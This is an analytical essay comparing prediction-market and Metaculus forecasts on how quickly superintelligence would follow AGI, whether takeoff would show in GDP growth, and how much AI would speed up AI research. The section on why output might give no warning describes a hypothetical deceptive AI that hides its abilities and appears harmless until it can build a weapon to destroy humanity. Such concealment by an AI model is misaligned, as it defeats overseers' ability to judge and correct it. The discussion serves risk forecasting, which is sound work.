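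The two-year gap between the upper quartiles is only a slight contradiction, because the curves are so flat at that distance that two years covers very little probability. The chance of waiting more than 135 months was 25% for superintelligent AI, by definition, and about 27% for the oracle, again by interpolating on a logarithmic scale. A difference of two percentage points could easily be noise. The oracle's upper quartile went from 119 months in November 2024 to 97.8 in early 2025 and then to 159 in October, while its median never moved by more than about three months. Only nine people joined the question in that time. With 240 forecasters, a handful of new or revised forecasts with long tails would be enough to make the curves cross.

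Some forecasters may also reject the premise that an oracle comes no later, and the answers to Haifisch's question are consistent with that view. But people who held it strongly would probably raise the oracle's median as well as its upper quartile, and the oracle's median has been lower than the other question's at every date when both medians are known.

The gap between the medians of the oracle and superintelligent-AI questions shrank from 27 months in September 2024 to 22.5 in November 2024 and about 10 in October 2025. This may be because more new forecasters joined one question than the other, rather than because forecasters now expect AI to need less additional time to go from answering questions to running companies and designing robots. From November 2024 to October 2025, 49 people joined the superintelligent-AI question, and they could have held up to 77% of its weight by the end.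 Only nine joined the oracle question, and they could have held at most 27%. Unless many of the oracle question's older forecasters updated their forecasts, its median still mostly reflected earlier opinions.

If the oracle question's median had fallen in the same proportion as the superintelligent-AI question's median over those eleven months, it would have been about 15 months in October 2025 instead of 22.4. This is a guess, since newer forecasters on the oracle question might have held different views. The superintelligent-AI question is the better source for a single current forecast of the interval because it has more forecasters and newer forecasts.

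## What do Manifold's markets imply about the interval?

Manifold traders have bet on whether the interval will be six months or less, and on the dates of AGI and superintelligence separately. The date markets have more traders and are more informative. Their prices in June 2025 implied at least a 35% chance that, if AGI arrives by the end of 2028, superintelligence will take more than two years to follow.

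### Markets on a six-month takeoff

In Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, a takeoff counts as fast if someone creates a superintelligence and a superintelligence causes significant and disruptive change, both within six months of the first AGI. The first AGI can itself be the superintelligence. A system counts as AGI if experts generally agree that it meets their criteria. Fusion power, major advances in medicine, mass layoffs, or solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics or physics would each be enough to count as disruptive change.

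Because of the second condition, a short interval doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. If superintelligence came four months after AGI but changed nothing outside the laboratory for another three months, the takeoff wouldn't count as fast. But this condition is probably easy to meet, since AI was solving long-standing mathematical problems by autumn 2026 and a superintelligence could presumably solve another within weeks.

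The market had 16 traders when Manifold displayed the March 2025 prices below, and 20 by February 2026.

| Date of a fast takeoff | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Before 2026 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Before 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| Before 2030 | 42% | 20% |
| After 2030 / Never | 76% | 84% |

The 84% in the last row covers slow takeoffs, fast takeoffs after 2030 and the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI, so it doesn't mean that traders expected a slow takeoff. Dividing the price of "Before 2030" by the chance of AGI before 2030 gives an estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is once AGI exists. On 17 April 2025, the page for Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) listed AGI before 2030 at 60%. With the March price of 42%, that would imply about a 70% chance of a fast takeoff before 2030 if AGI arrives before then.

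But the same page listed superintelligence before 2030 at only 24%, and a fast takeoff before 2030 can't happen without it. At those prices, the share could be at most 40%. Differences in how the milestones are worded may explain part of the inconsistency, but the fast-takeoff price was probably too high.

Another market relies on votes by Manifold users. A monthly poll asks them whether "weak" AGI exists, where "weak" means only that the system need not manipulate the physical world. The poll doesn't use Metaculus' four tests. The market's creator planned a matching poll on superintelligence from September 2024. Neither poll defines its milestone further. The interval starts in the first month when more people vote yes than no on AGI. The market resolves YES if superintelligence gets a yes majority less than seven months later, or before AGI does. It resolves NO if the majority comes seven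 or more months later.

Deciding the question by vote avoids arguments about tests, but it measures how fast opinion changes, which may have little to do with how fast AI improves. If voters refused to call anything AGI until an AI was far ahead of most people, both votes could succeed within a few months of each other even if the takeoff had lasted ten years. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025. Opinion may have moved more slowly. A separate Manifold market, which repeats an AGI poll every year and closes once a majority says yes, was still open in April 2026.

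Manifold also has a market on whether superintelligence will come less than a year after continual learning, the ability of an AI to keep learning from experience as people do. It stood at 33% with 12 traders in June 2026, according to a list on the website Accrue. Continual learning could come before or after AGI, so this price by itself is weak evidence about the interval. Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* is about acceleration, so it resolves NO if AI briefly passes human level and then stops improving, however quickly it got there.

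### Prices that add up to more than 100%

The options in the fast-takeoff market overlap, since a takeoff before 2027 is also a takeoff before 2030, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. All five together came to 133% in March 2025 and 114.5% in February 2026. "Before 2030" and "After 2030 / Never" can't both come true, so those two should add up to 100%, but they came to 118% in March 2025 and 104% in February 2026. Read literally, they should add up to slightly less than 100%, because a takeoff during 2030 fits neither.

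Such totals are possible in Manifold's "unlinked" multiple-choice format, where each option is a separate yes/no market and only trading keeps the prices consistent. The fast-takeoff market appears to use this format, which a trader recommended for sets of dates in a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?*.

In March 2025, a trader could have bought a NO share in "Before 2030" for M0.58 and a NO share in "After 2030 / Never" for M0.24. At least one of them had to pay M1, so buying both for M0.82 would have earned a safe profit of M0.18, or 22%. But the trader might have had to wait almost five years for it, and even a modest purchase would have moved the prices in such a small market. By February 2026, the available profit had fallen to about 4%. Traders had bet about M1,700 in total by then, less than Manifold gives two new users for signing up.

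Other errors were smaller. In February 2026, after both dates had passed, "Before 2025" still had a higher probability than "Before 2026", even though anything that happens before 2025 also happens before 2026.

These prices are more safely read as a range. In March 2025, the chance of a fast takeoff before 2030 was 42% going by the price of that option, but at most 24% going by the 76% for "After 2030 / Never". In February 2026, the two figures were 20% and 16%. Traders had become more doubtful about a fast takeoff this decade on either reading, although a fall in the chance of AGI this decade would also have lowered both figures.

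### What a pair of date markets implies

Manifold user RemNi created one series of markets on AGI and another on superintelligence, each with a market for every year. The markets define AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence as one that is clearly better than the best humans in every field, including social skills and general wisdom. In both series, someone has to create the system and announce it publicly before the deadline.

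Suppose AGI arrives before 2029 and superintelligence follows within two years. Superintelligence must then arrive before 2031. So if *a* is the probability of AGI before 2029 and *s* is the probability of superintelligence before 2031, short intervals can account for at most *s* of the probability in *a*. The rest must belong to longer intervals, or to cases where superintelligence never comes:

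share of intervals longer than two years ≥ (a − s) / a = 1 − s/a

Forecasting AI Futures, a blog that compared AGI forecasts across several platforms, reported a Manifold price of 57% for AGI before 2029 in February 2025. The price for superintelligence before 2031 was 33% on 17 April. Together, these prices imply at least a 42% chance that superintelligence does not arrive before 2031 if AGI arrives before 2029. However, the AGI price had fallen to 48% by 17 April, and using both prices from that day lowers the minimum to 31%.

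In June 2025, Manifold displayed both series together, with AGI before 2029 at 48% and superintelligence before 2031 at 31%. The minimum was then 35%. The same method works for other lengths of interval:

| Interval longer than | Superintelligence market | Price | Minimum share, if AGI arrives before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Before 2030 | 23% | 52% |
| 2 years | Before 2031 | 31% | 35% |
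| 3 years | Before 2032 | 40% | 17% |
| 4 years | Before 2033 | 44% | 8% |
| 5 years | Before 2034 | 49% | 0% |

So traders collectively gave at most a 48% chance of a takeoff of a year or less if AGI arrived before 2029. The two-year result doesn't depend much on the AGI date either. Pairing AGI before 2028 with superintelligence before 2030 gives a minimum of 30%, and pairing AGI before 2031 with superintelligence before 2033 gives 32%.

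The true share of intervals longer than two years is probably well above 35%. It would be 35% only if every superintelligence built before 2031 came no more than two years after an AGI built before 2029, but some would presumably follow an AGI built in 2029 or 2030.

If superintelligence can't come before AGI, the markets also imply that at most about 90% of the intervals could be longer than two years. Traders gave superintelligence a 19% chance of arriving before 2029, and AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2027. That leaves at least a 5% chance that both arrive in 2027 or 2028, less than two years apart. Five points out of 48 is about 10%, so at least that share of the intervals must be shorter than two years. The Metaculus median of 28.1 months puts at least half of the intervals above two years, which is consistent with a range of 35% to 90%, but almost any other forecast would be too.

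The minimum is also sensitive to errors in the prices. If each of the two June prices were wrong by up to five percentage points, the minimum could be anywhere from 16% to 51%. Errors of about a point certainly occurred. In April 2025, AGI before 2038 was priced at 79% and AGI before 2039 at 78%, although the second must be at least as likely as the first. The superintelligence market had only 63 traders that month.

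The two markets also have to use compatible standards. In February 2026, a Manifold market with 146 traders gave about a 29% chance that most AI researchers would agree by 2030 that superintelligence exists. Although that is close to the 31% above, the market's resolution depends on a survey of researchers, and one trader complained that its definition of superintelligence was the usual definition of AGI. An interval calculated from this market and RemNi's AGI markets would include both the length of the takeoff and the time researchers take to agree that superintelligence exists.

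### Is a five-year gap too long?

In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, a trader called AkramChoudhary noted that the median date was in 2028 for AGI and 2033 for superintelligence, and asked why people expected the second step to take five years. The trader argued that investment would rise enormously once AGI appeared, because superintelligence would be far more valuable than AGI. AGI could also automate AI research, the trader added, and reach superintelligence in about a year.

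Another trader replied that developers might run out of useful data, or that computing power and energy might become serious bottlenecks. If AGI arrived only after larger models had begun to bring much smaller gains, even self-improving AI might not overcome the problem quickly. But this trader also thought five years was too long, because AGI in 2028 or 2029 would come too early for diminishing returns to delay superintelligence by that much. A third trader saw superintelligence as a huge geopolitical project for 2027 to 2031 that would depend on building more hardware.

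The hardware argument seems the strongest reason to expect a long gap, because AI researchers that work a hundred times faster still have to wait for power stations and chip factories. Astral Codex Ten adds that technological progress needs a lot of tinkering by many people at one level before anyone finds the insights that lead to the next. The blogger gives a 50% chance that the gap will be less than ten years and a 25% chance that it will be less than two. However, this forecast uses an especially demanding end point, an AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories.

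All three traders took five years to be the market's expected interval, but this doesn't follow from the prices. By June 2025 the medians had moved to early 2029 for AGI and mid-2034 for superintelligence, still about five years apart. The probability was 71% for AGI before 2032 and 44% for superintelligence before 2033. By the same formula, up to 62% of the cases with AGI before 2032 could have had an interval of a year or less. Traders could therefore have put most of their probability on very short takeoffs, and the rest on takeoffs long enough to keep the superintelligence median five years later.

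AkramChoudhary's one-year estimate fits the market prices less well if AGI comes early. For AGI before 2029, the prices imply a less than 50% chance of such a short interval, so anyone confident in the estimate had a reason to buy shares in early superintelligence.

### How the AGI prices changed in 2026

By April 2026, the price of AGI before 2029 had fallen to 29%, with 249 traders. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* fell from 33% in June 2025 to 15% in May 2026, when it had 305 traders. These declines alone don't imply a longer or shorter interval, because the minimum depends on the ratio of the superintelligence price to the AGI price. If the price of superintelligence before 2031 had fallen in the same proportion as that of AGI before 2029, to about 19%, the minimum would still be 35%. Combining the 29% with the June 2025 price of 31% for superintelligence would give a minimum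 below zero, which wouldn't rule anything out.

The rules of the AGI markets had also changed. In November 2025, a moderator tied them to Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If that market resolves NO for a year and every year before it, the corresponding market in RemNi's series also resolves NO. The linked market's creator wants to identify truly human-level intelligence, in mental ability only, and to avoid a YES on a technicality, but describes the definition as "a work in progress". Some of the fall in price may therefore reflect a stricter standard for AGI, which would also shorten the interval by giving AGI a later date.

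### Real-money markets

There appears to be no real-money market on the interval, or even on when superintelligence will arrive. The closest are on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. In early 2025, prices on the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi implied a 27% and 24% chance of an announcement that year, according to Forecasting AI Futures. The Information, a technology news site, later reported prices of 11% to 15% for the following year. In April 2026, prices on a Solflare market implied a 26% chance of an announcement before 2028 and a 44% chance before 2030.

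An announcement of AGI is a poor guide even to when the interval starts. Forecasting AI Futures points out that OpenAI could declare AGI as marketing. OpenAI also reportedly had an agreement with Microsoft that defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, and under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI could therefore have commercial reasons to announce AGI early or late, and a trader could predict the announcement correctly without any view on how soon superintelligence would follow.

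## What do forecasts of economic growth say about takeoff?

Measuring takeoff by economic growth avoids having to decide what counts as AGI or superintelligence. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

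Either doubling would require growth far above current rates. According to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, the International Monetary Fund projected in October 2025 that the world economy would grow 3.1% in 2026. At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. For a takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year period in which output also doubled.

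A takeoff that counts as "slow" under Christiano's test can still take only a few years. Suppose that growth is 3% one year and then 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%. Output more than doubles over the four years that end with the 48% year, so this takeoff passes the test, even though the economy nearly triples in a single year just six years after growing by 3%. The research project AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and calls a takeoff of months or years "moderate".

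Christiano argues, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), that anyone who can build something remarkable could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that the worse version would already be valuable. British GDP grew so smoothly that the Industrial Revolution is hard to pick out, and chess engines also improved gradually. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will have an economic boom as a warning that something more extreme is coming, and researchers will be able to test AI systems that are slightly less capable than people. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

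### Why output might give no warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence kills everyone, with no boom in between. In his debate with Christiano, he objected even to a description of fast takeoff in which growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year, because he doesn't expect a year of 3,000% growth either. He was willing to argue that the economy wouldn't double over four years before it first doubled in one year, but only if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days could count as the one-year doubling.

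Some of his reasons would apply even if AI improved smoothly. Regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, as they have with self-driving cars, but a dangerous AI wouldn't need their approval to act. A deceptive AI could also hide its abilities. In an example from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an AI with an IQ of 200 needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, and its IQ doubles every six months. Its best strategy is to appear harmless for a year, during which the economy would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities would allow.

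Another reason is that a steady trend in AI can produce a sudden change in GDP. Suppose that people produce 100 units of output a year and AI produces 0.1, and that AI's output grows tenfold every year. Total output goes from 100.1 to 101, 110, 200 and then 1,100. AI's growth rate stays the same, but the economy's growth rate rises from 1% a year to 450% within three years, and the economy fails Christiano's test. If AI's output only doubled each year, total output would never double within a year. With growth of about 3% in the rest of the economy, the dividing line between passing and failing the test is AI output that slightly more than triples each year. This example leaves out bottlenecks, which would slow the change.

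Yudkowsky also doubts that AI itself will improve smoothly. He points to nuclear weapons, which a country either has or doesn't have, and to human evolution. Brain size roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. He argues that AI companies are looking for usefulness and would probably find such an easy improvement soon.

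This is a good answer to the evolutionary analogy, and Yudkowsky partly accepts it. But it doesn't address regulation or deception, the objections that matter most for a test based on GDP. Christiano could be right that AI will improve gradually and still be wrong by his own definition.

### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus has hosted a question on Christiano's test since March 2018. In April 2022, forecasters gave a 69% chance that the four-year doubling would come first, down about four points since the two men's debate. By April 2025, the forecast in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) had fallen to 57%, with quartiles of 40% and 65%, and in June 2026 it was 56%. Only three people joined the question in those fourteen months, so the forecast may have been stable partly because few people were paying attention.

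The table shows this forecast with the other main forecasts of growth.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Newest forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | 69% (April 2022) | 56% (June 2026) | 224 |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | – | 61% (September 2025) | 45 |
| Four-year doubling before 2050 | 34% (December 2024) | 40% (June 2026) | 94 |
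| 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 57% (autumn 2024) | 58% (October 2025) | 174 |
| Years from AGI to a 25% jump in output | 3.4 (October 2025) | 3.35 (July 2026) | 69 |
| Date of a 30% jump in output | March 2051 (autumn 2024) | October 2059 (February 2026) | 114 |
| Date of transformative AI | June 2037 (July 2025) | June 2039 (June 2026) | 174 |

The 61% comes from Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). This version requires output to grow by 9% a year for eight years before it grows by 41% a year for two years. The five-point difference from the original test means little because there were so few forecasters.

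The third row is harder to reconcile with the first. A yes on Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling of world output, and both questions run to 2050, so its 56% forecast should be no higher than the forecast for Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), which was 40%.

The most likely explanation is that forecasters answer the first question assuming that output will double in either four years or one. A one-year doubling also produces a four-year doubling, unless output was shrinking beforehand, so the 40% covers both slow and fast takeoffs. Splitting the 40% in the ratio 56 to 44 gives about a 22% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, an 18% chance of a fast one, and a 60% chance that neither doubling happens. On this reading, quoting the 56% as the probability of a slow takeoff overstates it by a factor of two and a half. If forecasters didn't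 make that assumption, the two forecasts contradict each other.

If a superintelligence kills everyone before output has doubled, which Yudkowsky considers the most likely outcome, Metaculus will never score the forecasts. Forecasters who want good scores therefore have no reason to allow for this outcome, and their forecasts probably underweight it.

A slow takeoff is also hard to combine with a short interval. Suppose that superintelligence arrives 28 months after weak AGI, as in the newest median forecast, and that a one-year doubling of output begins as soon as it arrives. If growth was normal until weak AGI, output would have to grow by about 32% a year from then on for the four-year doubling to come first. An AI that can pass an SAT and play an Atari game is unlikely to cause such fast growth. Someone who expects both a 28-month interval and a slow takeoff must therefore expect growth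 to speed up before weak AGI, or expect superintelligence to take some years to transform the economy.

### How soon would growth follow AGI?

Metaculus forecasters seem to expect a delay between AGI and very rapid economic growth. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) concerns the first year in which world real GDP is 25% higher than in every previous year. In October 2025, Metaculus displayed a median of 3.4 years, with quartiles of −1.6 and 13.9. The title doesn't specify whether a positive number means before or after AGI, but "after" is more sensible because the other forecasts put very rapid growth later than AGI.

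On that reading, forecasters gave more than a 25% chance that the jump comes before AGI. Some may expect narrower AI to cause a boom, while others may have a very demanding definition of AGI. The tails are odd, however, because in early 2025 forecasters gave a 4.9% chance to a jump more than fifty years before AGI. No such jump has happened yet, so that would require AGI to be more than fifty years away.

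The median is also unstable. It was 5.05 years in June 2026, with 67 forecasters, but Metaculus displayed 3.35 years a month later, with 69. A few forecasters can evidently move the median by more than a year and a half, so the apparent agreement between the October 2025 and July 2026 medians is partly luck.

Forecasters are less confident about faster growth. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020) gives a 58% chance that output grows by at least 30% in one of the fifteen years after human-level AI. The forecast has barely changed since autumn 2024, when the community prediction for Barnett's question was 57%. The unweighted mean was lower then, at 51.7%, because some forecasters gave very low probabilities. The question with the 25% threshold implies about a 76% chance of a jump by fifteen years after AGI. This is higher partly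 because the threshold is lower and partly because the question also counts jumps that happen before AGI.

A third forecast, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024), is lower still. Its median was 9.45% in June 2025, with quartiles of 3.9% and 23.3%, and 7.41% in the second half of 2026, with quartiles of 3.38% and 11.6%.

If this means average growth over the five years after AGI, the median fits a 25% jump well, because one year of 25% growth and four years of 3.1% average about 7% a year. The upper quartile of 11.6% doesn't fit. If there is more than a 25% chance that growth has reached 25% before AGI arrives, and rapid growth continues, there should be at least that much chance of average growth far above 11.6%. Forecasters may expect a brief boom, but it seems more likely that the 35 people who answered one question disagree with the 69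 who answered the other.

### Why is the date for 30% growth so late?

The forecasts for calendar dates seem to imply a much slower takeoff. In October 2025, the median date for the first 30% jump in world GDP was January 2055, with quartiles of December 2035 and 2123. In September 2025, the median for transformative AI was December 2040. By February 2026, the dates were further apart, at October 2059 for the jump and May 2040 for transformative AI, according to a copy of the forecasts on Longterm Wiki. In the same copy, the forecast for a 25% jump was only 4.07 years after AGI.

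The difference between 25% and 30% explains very little of this. If the growth rate doubled every year, it would go from 25% to 30% in three months. Even if the rate rose by only a tenth each year, it would get there in about two years.

A bigger reason is that the date question includes futures in which 30% growth never happens. Suppose human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually and leads to 30% growth in 58% of cases. The overall probability that the jump has happened reaches 50% only once it has happened in 86% of the cases that lead to 30% growth (0.50 / 0.58 = 0.86). The median date for the jump is therefore late even among the futures in which it happens.

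The AGI forecasts give a rough idea of how late the jump in growth might come. In June 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033, with quartiles of March 2029 and June 2041. A lognormal curve fitted to the wait for general AI gives an 86% chance that it arrives by about 2052. Allowing a few years for growth to follow puts the median date for a 30% jump in the mid-2050s. A median AGI date in the early 2030s and a short delay before growth can therefore be consistent with a median of 2055 or 2059 for the jump.

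Longterm Wiki describes transformative AI as AI that compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years, which could happen without GDP growing by 30%. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) gave it only an 11% chance of coming after 2100, whereas the 30% jump had a 25% chance of coming after 2123 even in the October 2025 forecast. People who expect AI to transform research but doubt that GDP will ever grow so fast could explain most of the gap between the two medians.

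Differences in criteria can't explain every discrepancy. In late 2024, Metaculus' question on Bryan Caplan's bet about real gross world product implied about a 16% chance that output would exceed its previous peak by 30% in any year before 2043. The date question, which uses the same threshold, gave a 25% chance of this by December 2035, seven years earlier. Manifold has also asked whether the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a single year. The version with a 2043 deadline stood at 45% in July 2025, with 30 traders, and the version with a 2035 deadline stood at 25% in May 2025, with 44 traders.

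The 16% came from only 37 forecasters, and the name of an economist known for winning bets may have influenced them. The Manifold prices agree more closely with the Metaculus date question on the probability of explosive growth before 2035 than before 2043. Forecasts of explosive growth by the early 2040s range from 16% to 45%, depending on the question.

Forecasts for the size of the economy are closer to the forecast on the date question. Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) had a median of $348 trillion in January 2025, with quartiles of $191 trillion and $1,115 trillion. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* put world GDP at $80 trillion, which would grow to about $177 trillion by 2047 at 3.1% a year. If growth jumped to 25% in 2038 and stayed there, output in 2047 would be about $1,000 trillion. Forecasters gave a little over a 25% chance of an economy that large, which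 is compatible with a median date in the 2050s for 30% growth.

A few people expect far more extreme growth. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000% in a single* gave a 22% chance of such growth before 2050 and a 35% chance before 2100. Output would have to multiply more than a hundredfold within the year. One commenter objected that neither raw materials nor the workforce could grow that much. The market had 14 traders, so its prices mainly show that some people take Yudkowsky's kind of discontinuity seriously.

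### Measuring surprise

Sudden progress should also surprise forecasters. A Metaculus question relies on this to test for discontinuous progress around human-level machine intelligence, meaning progress far ahead of past trends. People could disagree about which trend to extrapolate, so the question uses a Metaculus forecast instead. It resolves yes if the forecast odds of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 at least triple within any two months.

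*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* describes the tripling as a separate question and gives the period as one month. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces the full wording, which gives the period as two months and uses the tripling as the test for a discontinuity. The odds must triple in both the community prediction and the Metaculus prediction, which is a separate aggregate.

Odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, so tripling the odds to 4.5 raises the forecast to 81.8%. For comparison, after DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui, Metaculus forecasters raised their probability that a Go program would beat a professional from 30% to 90%, which multiplied their odds by 21.

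The test worked better when forecasters were unsure about parity, which requires a machine to pass for a human expert in physics, mathematics and computer science. In November 2025, about 2,800 forecasters on Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) already put the probability at 96%. Tripling the odds would now raise it only to 98.6%. A few cautious people might cause that change by updating old forecasts, even if AI had done nothing unexpected. The Manifold market's price of 76%, from 15 traders, is therefore weak evidence for a sudden takeoff.

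The question also measures surprise about the period before parity, not the period between parity and superintelligence. Forecasters who are already almost sure of parity can't become much surer when it arrives. AI could reach parity when people expected and become superintelligent a week later without anyone's odds of parity tripling.

### Is GDP a good measure of takeoff?

A GDP forecast depends on views about both AI and economics, and the views about economics may matter more. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. Even in this scenario, experts expected the US economy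 to grow by only about 4% a year.

At 4%, output takes almost eighteen years to double. Many of these respondents could therefore imagine something close to a takeoff in AI that would fall far short of Christiano's test. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. If the same is true on Metaculus, a fall in expected growth after AGI may not be evidence about the interval.

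GDP can also rise by nearly the same amount after a large advance as after an enormous one. Suppose half the spending on a basket of goods goes to things AI can make and half to things it can't. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the same money buys about 1.8 times as many baskets, and if ten thousand times cheaper, 2.0 times as many. Being a thousand times better at production adds little because the other half of the basket already accounts for nearly all the cost.

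The most serious problem with using GDP growth as a warning is that it may speed up too late. Building factories and developing products takes years, and companies or governments may keep their best AI for themselves. An AI could help someone win a war or seize political power before it visibly affected world output, so people could lose control of what happens next while GDP was still growing normally.

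Bettors have tried to work around these problems. In one bet that Caplan describes in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by 30% in any year before 2043. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* recommends a Metaculus question on the same jump in energy use, because an AI that overpowered humanity might cause GDP to collapse while using more energy than ever. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* refers to world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", which allows for bad statistics but leaves Caplan to decide whether he has lost.

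Christiano asks critics of GDP to name a better measure. He is willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any other measure Yudkowsky considers important, and he is sceptical of a theory that makes no prediction about any of them. This is a fair challenge, although Yudkowsky could reply that the abilities he worries about can't be safely measured in advance.

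GDP at least lets people settle a disagreement. In August 2026, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US real GDP per person would rise by 15% within a year by the end of 2033, which implies a probability of 20%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) names the official data series and measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession can't win the bet. It counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems, and specifies which revision of the data to use if growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%. No question about AGI or superintelligence on Metaculus or Manifold has terms that clear. But the fast-growth side can collect only after the boom appears in the official figures, and a takeoff might already be over by then.

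## What do forecasts of AI-driven research speedups add?

Economic growth comes late in a takeoff, after companies have deployed AI. Recursive self-improvement, the main argument for a short interval, would show up earlier, as faster AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) focuses on improvements in software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. Developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas factories need time to produce a better chip at scale.

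### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than with humans alone. In their forecast accompanying the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. One uses AI to improve its algorithms, and the other cannot use AI built after 2024. Neither can greatly increase its computing power. If the first achieves in one week what would take the second five weeks, the multiplier is 5.

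Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier of 5 to a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and is cheap enough to run as many copies. They assign 25 to a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the best researcher's whole job. They think people alone would need about four years to get from the first to the second, unless the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher (a 15% chance). With a constant multiplier of 5, the four years shrink to about ten months. If the multiplier instead climbs from 5 to 25, rising by the same percentage with each unit of progress, the four years shrink to about five months.

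Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates for the later steps are 19 years of human-only work to get from a superhuman researcher to one vastly better than any person, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence. The medians for all three steps add up to 118 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to do this work in about a year, because they expect the research speed multiplier to reach 250 and then 2,000. If it stayed at 5, the work would take almost 24 years. The interval therefore depends much more on whether the multiplier keeps rising than on the first speedup.

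### Why faster coding doesn't make research equally fast

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster, but they expect research as a whole to be only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next. One big training run usually uses most of a company's chips. Its research teams share the rest, and each might manage one small training run a week, which would take just as long even if an AI wrote the code for it in seconds.

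Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, expresses this limit. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the formula to forecast the automation of AI research. (METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.)

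Scarce computing power reduces the gain further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. If the labour goes faster but the computing power stays the same, algorithms improve only by the square root of the labour speedup. Combining the two formulas gives:

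| Share of researchers' work automated | Speedup of the labour | Progress multiplier with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 96% | 25 | 5 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 |

On these assumptions, a multiplier of 5 requires AI to take over nearly all of the work, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 5 for a superhuman coder seems high. Even if computing power were no constraint, a hundredfold speedup in coding would make research five times faster only if coding took up about 81% of research time. Kokotajlo and Lifland also count gains from reorganising the work. Companies now run several projects at once partly so that one team can use the chips while another writes code, and with instant coding they could presumably concentrate on the most promising project. This may be right, but it means the estimate depends on guesses about management as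 well as about AI, and they admit that they don't know the true figure.

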